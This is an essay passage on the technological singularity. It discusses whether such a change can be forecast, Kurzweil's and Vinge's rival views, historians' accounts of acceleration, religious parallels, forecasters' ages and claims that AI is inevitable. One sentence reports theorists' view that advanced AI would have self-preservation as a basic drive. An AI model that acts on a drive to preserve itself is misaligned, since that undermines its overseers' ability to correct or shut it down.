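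Faster change does make forecasting harder. *Futures Past* (Koselleck, 2004) quotes the Renaissance historian Francesco Guicciardini, who warned that forecasters build each conclusion on the one before, so a single error invalidates the whole forecast. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a chain of ten steps is right only 35 per cent of the time. Faster change puts more of these steps into each decade. But a forecast of one step is as reliable as before, and there is no date after which all forecasts fail.

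Superior intelligence creates a different problem because its actions are hard to predict in detail. Anyone who could predict every move of a much stronger chess player could play the same moves and be just as strong. A weaker player therefore can't foresee every move, but can still predict that they will lose. An ape could not have imagined a rifle, but it could still have expected a determined hunter to win.

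These predictions work because the opponent's goal is known. If nobody knows what a superhuman mind wants, the outcome is much harder to foresee, although the same is true of a human dictator whose plans are unknown. Some theorists have argued that self-preservation would be a basic drive of advanced AI, which would make even an unfamiliar mind partly predictable. Vinge considered superhuman minds unknowable, but he still expected them to exchange information far faster than speech allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

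History can also be unpredictable without rapid change or superior intelligence. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods. Anyone who could have predicted the exact content of the theory of relativity in 1800 would already have discovered it. Because new knowledge changes what people do, part of the future has always been unpredictable.

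Superior intelligence might also deprive people of hindsight. Nobody in 1800 could have foreseen the atomic bomb, but historians can now explain how it came about. A dog that lives through its owners' divorce never learns what a divorce is. If the gap between people and strongly superhuman minds were that wide, people would not understand events even after they had happened. Human understanding may be less limited than a dog's, though, because people can use writing and mathematics to follow ideas they could not have found alone. Vinge drew this analogy but did not prove that such a gap exists.

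### Would civilisation stay human?

Kurzweil likes the comparison with a black hole but draws a different lesson from it. Physicists have never been inside a black hole, yet they can reason about what happens there. He thinks people can reason the same way about life after the singularity, and he makes many forecasts about it.

Kurzweil also expects the same civilisation to continue. In his view, people will merge with their machines, so the intelligence that takes over will still be human even if most of it is no longer biological. In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek (2025) reports that Kurzweil compares a mind to a picture file, which looks the same whether it is stored on a floppy disk or a flash drive. Sarosiek replies that experience depends on a living, vulnerable body, so copying the information might not preserve the experience.

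Nobody has a test that could settle this dispute. Even if Kurzweil is right about copying, his own figures make the word "human" hard to apply. If people's intelligence grew a millionfold, as he forecasts in the 2024 book, the original brain would account for about half a minute of a year's thinking. Vinge saw a similar problem with immortality. He thought a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it once was.

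Kurzweil can answer that adults also differ greatly from the infants they once were, and nobody says their lives ended when they grew up. This comparison supports his view better if the change is gradual and people choose it than if machines develop separately and people merge with them only to keep up.

### An older sense of acceleration

Historians have studied the feeling that time is speeding up without asking whether a singularity is coming. Reinhart Koselleck, who studied how the meanings of political words change, attributed this feeling to a growing gap between experience and expectation. Two hundred years ago, peasants made up as much as 80 per cent of the population in many parts of Europe. Christians expected one great change, the end of the world. Otherwise, peasants expected their lives to resemble their parents' lives, and they were usually right.

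In Koselleck's account, this began to change between about 1500 and 1800. Scientific discoveries, voyages to other continents and finally the French Revolution gave people reasons to expect a future unlike anything they had known. Experience became a poorer guide, and each generation felt it was living through a transition. The poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine wrote in 1851 that he had lived under eight systems of rule and ten governments since 1790. In 1884 the German writer Ludwig Büchner claimed that a century now brought nearly as much progress as a thousand years had in earlier times.

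Output per head in the leading economies was then growing by only one or two per cent a year. People can therefore have a strong feeling of acceleration without explosive growth, and those who feel it today may not be detecting anything new. But Koselleck thought the feeling had a real basis, since technology was shortening journeys and replacing old skills.

In *Social Acceleration* (2005), the sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguished three kinds of acceleration, in technology, in social change and in the pace of life. Technology speeds up when a journey or a message takes less time. Social change speeds up when jobs, families and habits change more often, so what people have learned stays useful for a shorter time. The pace of life rises when people fit more activities into each day.

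Faster technology should give people more free time, other things being equal. Suppose writing a letter takes ten minutes and an email takes five. Someone who replaces ten letters with ten emails saves 50 minutes, but someone who now writes thirty emails spends 50 minutes more. Rosa argued that activity often grows faster than technology saves time, so people feel rushed and want even faster technology.

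Rosa's distinction helps explain why life can feel faster while crop yields and life expectancy improve at their old pace. It also shows why a busy life is poor evidence for Kurzweil's law. Rosa thought social change could become so rapid that people lost any sense of direction and experienced constant movement without progress. That would resemble the stagnation Vinge described more than the breakthrough he expected.

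### Change without a precedent

Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history, takes the idea of a break more seriously. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), he argues that modern historical writing usually follows a subject that persists as it changes, such as a nation that industrialises or humanity as it gains knowledge. Later stages grow out of earlier ones, so a historian can connect them in a single story. Simon thinks people now expect some technological and environmental changes to break this pattern. A superhuman intelligence, for example, would be a new subject rather than a further stage in human development. He calls such a break "unprecedented change".

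Simon's idea gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that history would break off, and it clarifies the disagreement between Vinge and Kurzweil. In Kurzweil's account, humanity remains the subject of history after the singularity, so history continues, whereas in Vinge's, something else takes humanity's place.

Predicting the singularity from a curve drawn through farming, printing and the computer treats it as another event of the same kind. If the singularity has no precedent, those earlier events are a poor guide to when it will come. Good's feedback loop avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on extrapolating from past events.

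But people have often been too quick to call a change unprecedented. In 1840 Alexis de Tocqueville, writing about the rise of democracy, found "no parallel to what is occurring before my eyes", even in the most distant past. Sixteen years later, in *The Old Regime and the Revolution*, he argued that the French Revolution had continued a centralisation of power that began under the kings. A future historian might likewise trace superhuman machines back to the companies that built them and the human writing they learned from, though this might not explain what the machines did next.

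### A secular end of the world

Koselleck found one source of the idea of hurried time in Christianity. Martin Luther said that God would shorten the last days for the sake of the chosen, and that the past decade had held almost a whole century. Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse now use nearly the same ratio for AI. By 1793, when Maximilien Robespierre urged the French to hasten their revolution, people had come to see acceleration as their own task, and they expected it to lead to freedom and happiness on earth rather than to the Last Judgment.

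Many critics think the singularity is a new version of the religious story. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess compares Kurzweil with Hegel and with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist. All three describe the universe as moving towards a goal, the way an acorn grows into an oak. For Hegel, the divine Spirit returns to itself at the end of history. For Teilhard and Kurzweil, humanity uses science and technology to fill the universe with mind.

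Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses promised believers an escape from a corrupt world into a perfect one, where they would have purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil, in which people leave their mortal bodies for machines and virtual worlds. He also suggested that such promises can bring researchers prestige and funding.

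The usual reply is that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. Koselleck notes that the natural sciences grew partly out of astrology, and nobody rejects astronomy for that reason. Similarly, nuclear weapons are real even though fear of nuclear war resembles fear of the apocalypse.

Similar stories may also have separate causes. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that modern ideas of progress were a secular form of Christian hope. Hans Blumenberg answered that the idea of progress had its own origins, in the experience of science, and that people later extended it to answer the large questions religion had once answered. Blumenberg's argument would separate Kurzweil's record of computing prices from his claim that this record reveals the purpose of the universe. The record could be sound even if the claim about purpose is borrowed from religion.

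Bess makes a stronger objection when he says that nobody could verify or falsify such a vision without standing outside history. This is true of a cosmic purpose, but forecasts about computing power or human-level AI can be checked because they have dates, some of which have already passed.

### Dates within a lifetime

A religious or personal motive could still explain features of these forecasts that the evidence doesn't. For example, people often say that writers place the singularity just within their own lifetimes. The table gives the age each writer had reached or would have reached in the year he named.

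| Writer | Year of forecast | Year named | Writer's age in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | 1921 | 83 |
| Von Foerster | 1960 | 2026 | 115 |
| Good | 1965 | 2000, at the latest | 84 |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2030, at the latest | 86 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | 97 |
| Schmidhuber | 2006 | 2040 | 77 |

Five of the six dates fall when their writers would be between 77 and 97, so they could have hoped to see them, though some would have needed a lot of luck. The exception is von Foerster, who had no reason to look forward to his date. Kurzweil would need to live unusually long, but Sarosiek notes that Kurzweil, in a heading in his 2024 book, promises diligent people "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030, when he will be 82. Schmidhuber admitted that he wanted to witness the event himself.

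Six forecasts are far too few to establish a rule, and wishful thinking is not the only explanation. A middle-aged writer who looks 35 or 40 years ahead will usually name a year in his old age, whatever he hopes for. Published forecasts are also a biased sample, because people who expect the singularity in five hundred years have little reason to write a book announcing it.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the supposed pattern in 2012 on a larger collection of AI forecasts. They found no clear tendency for forecasters to predict human-level AI just before their own expected deaths. But over a third of the forecasts fell 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to matter to readers but far enough away that the forecaster would not soon be proved wrong.

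Religious predictions did not always fall within a lifetime either. Luther often expected the world to end in the current year or the next. But Nicholas of Cusa, writing in the fifteenth century, placed the end at the start of the eighteenth, and Jean Bodin thought the world might last through a cycle of 50,000 years. A near date is therefore weak evidence that a prediction has a religious origin.

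The comparison with religion better explains how a belief can survive failed predictions. Koselleck describes how Christians treated the failure of one prophecy as a sign that the next was more likely to come true. Several generations often passed between disappointments, and the promised event lay beyond this world, so ordinary experience could not refute it. Believers in the singularity make claims about machines and medicine within decades, which are easier to refute. If those claims fail, they can keep the belief only by moving the date or changing what counts as success.

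### How inevitability works

Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who think AI will probably transform society from those who are certain it will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom belongs to the first group. His 2009 forecast was conditional on technological development continuing and superintelligence being possible. Kurzweil, who has called the singularity humanity's "destiny", belongs to the second group.

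Including the distant past helps make a probable singularity seem inevitable. A century-long rise in computing power has identifiable causes, such as investment and better manufacturing, and it could stop if they did. The rise still depends on those causes if it belongs to a pattern that began with the Big Bang, although the longer pattern makes them seem much less important.

Fisher and Severini find a subtler form of the same reasoning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which rejects Kurzweil's extrapolations and relies on surveys of experts instead. About two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and believers in the singularity already had considerable influence in the field. The respondents may therefore have been repeating the extrapolations that Bostrom rejects. The suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much the extrapolations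 influenced the answers.

Sceptics can also treat a favourite curve as inevitable. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and rising. Modis had warned that his forecast was not rigorous, but his error shows that the ceiling of an S-curve can be as uncertain as the end date of a hyperbola.

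Vinge's case for inevitability was more practical. He thought competition would defeat any ban, because a ban would only ensure that someone else got the technology first. This argument is serious, but it is stronger for some technologies than for others. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but three decades later no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed, partly because many countries ban the attempt and a clone would give nobody much of an advantage. A superhuman machine would be far more tempting, so restraint would be harder, though not necessarily impossible.

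Competition also makes the belief partly self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies would both prefer to develop AI slowly, but each is convinced the other will race. Both then race, and each sees the other's speed as proof that it was right. Fisher and Severini argue that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is.

A trend that depends on belief in this way is unlikely to be a law of nature. It may continue for decades, but an agreement that both companies trusted could change it. Vinge also allowed for some choice. He compared humanity to people who start an avalanche and can't stop it, but who have some influence over where it begins.
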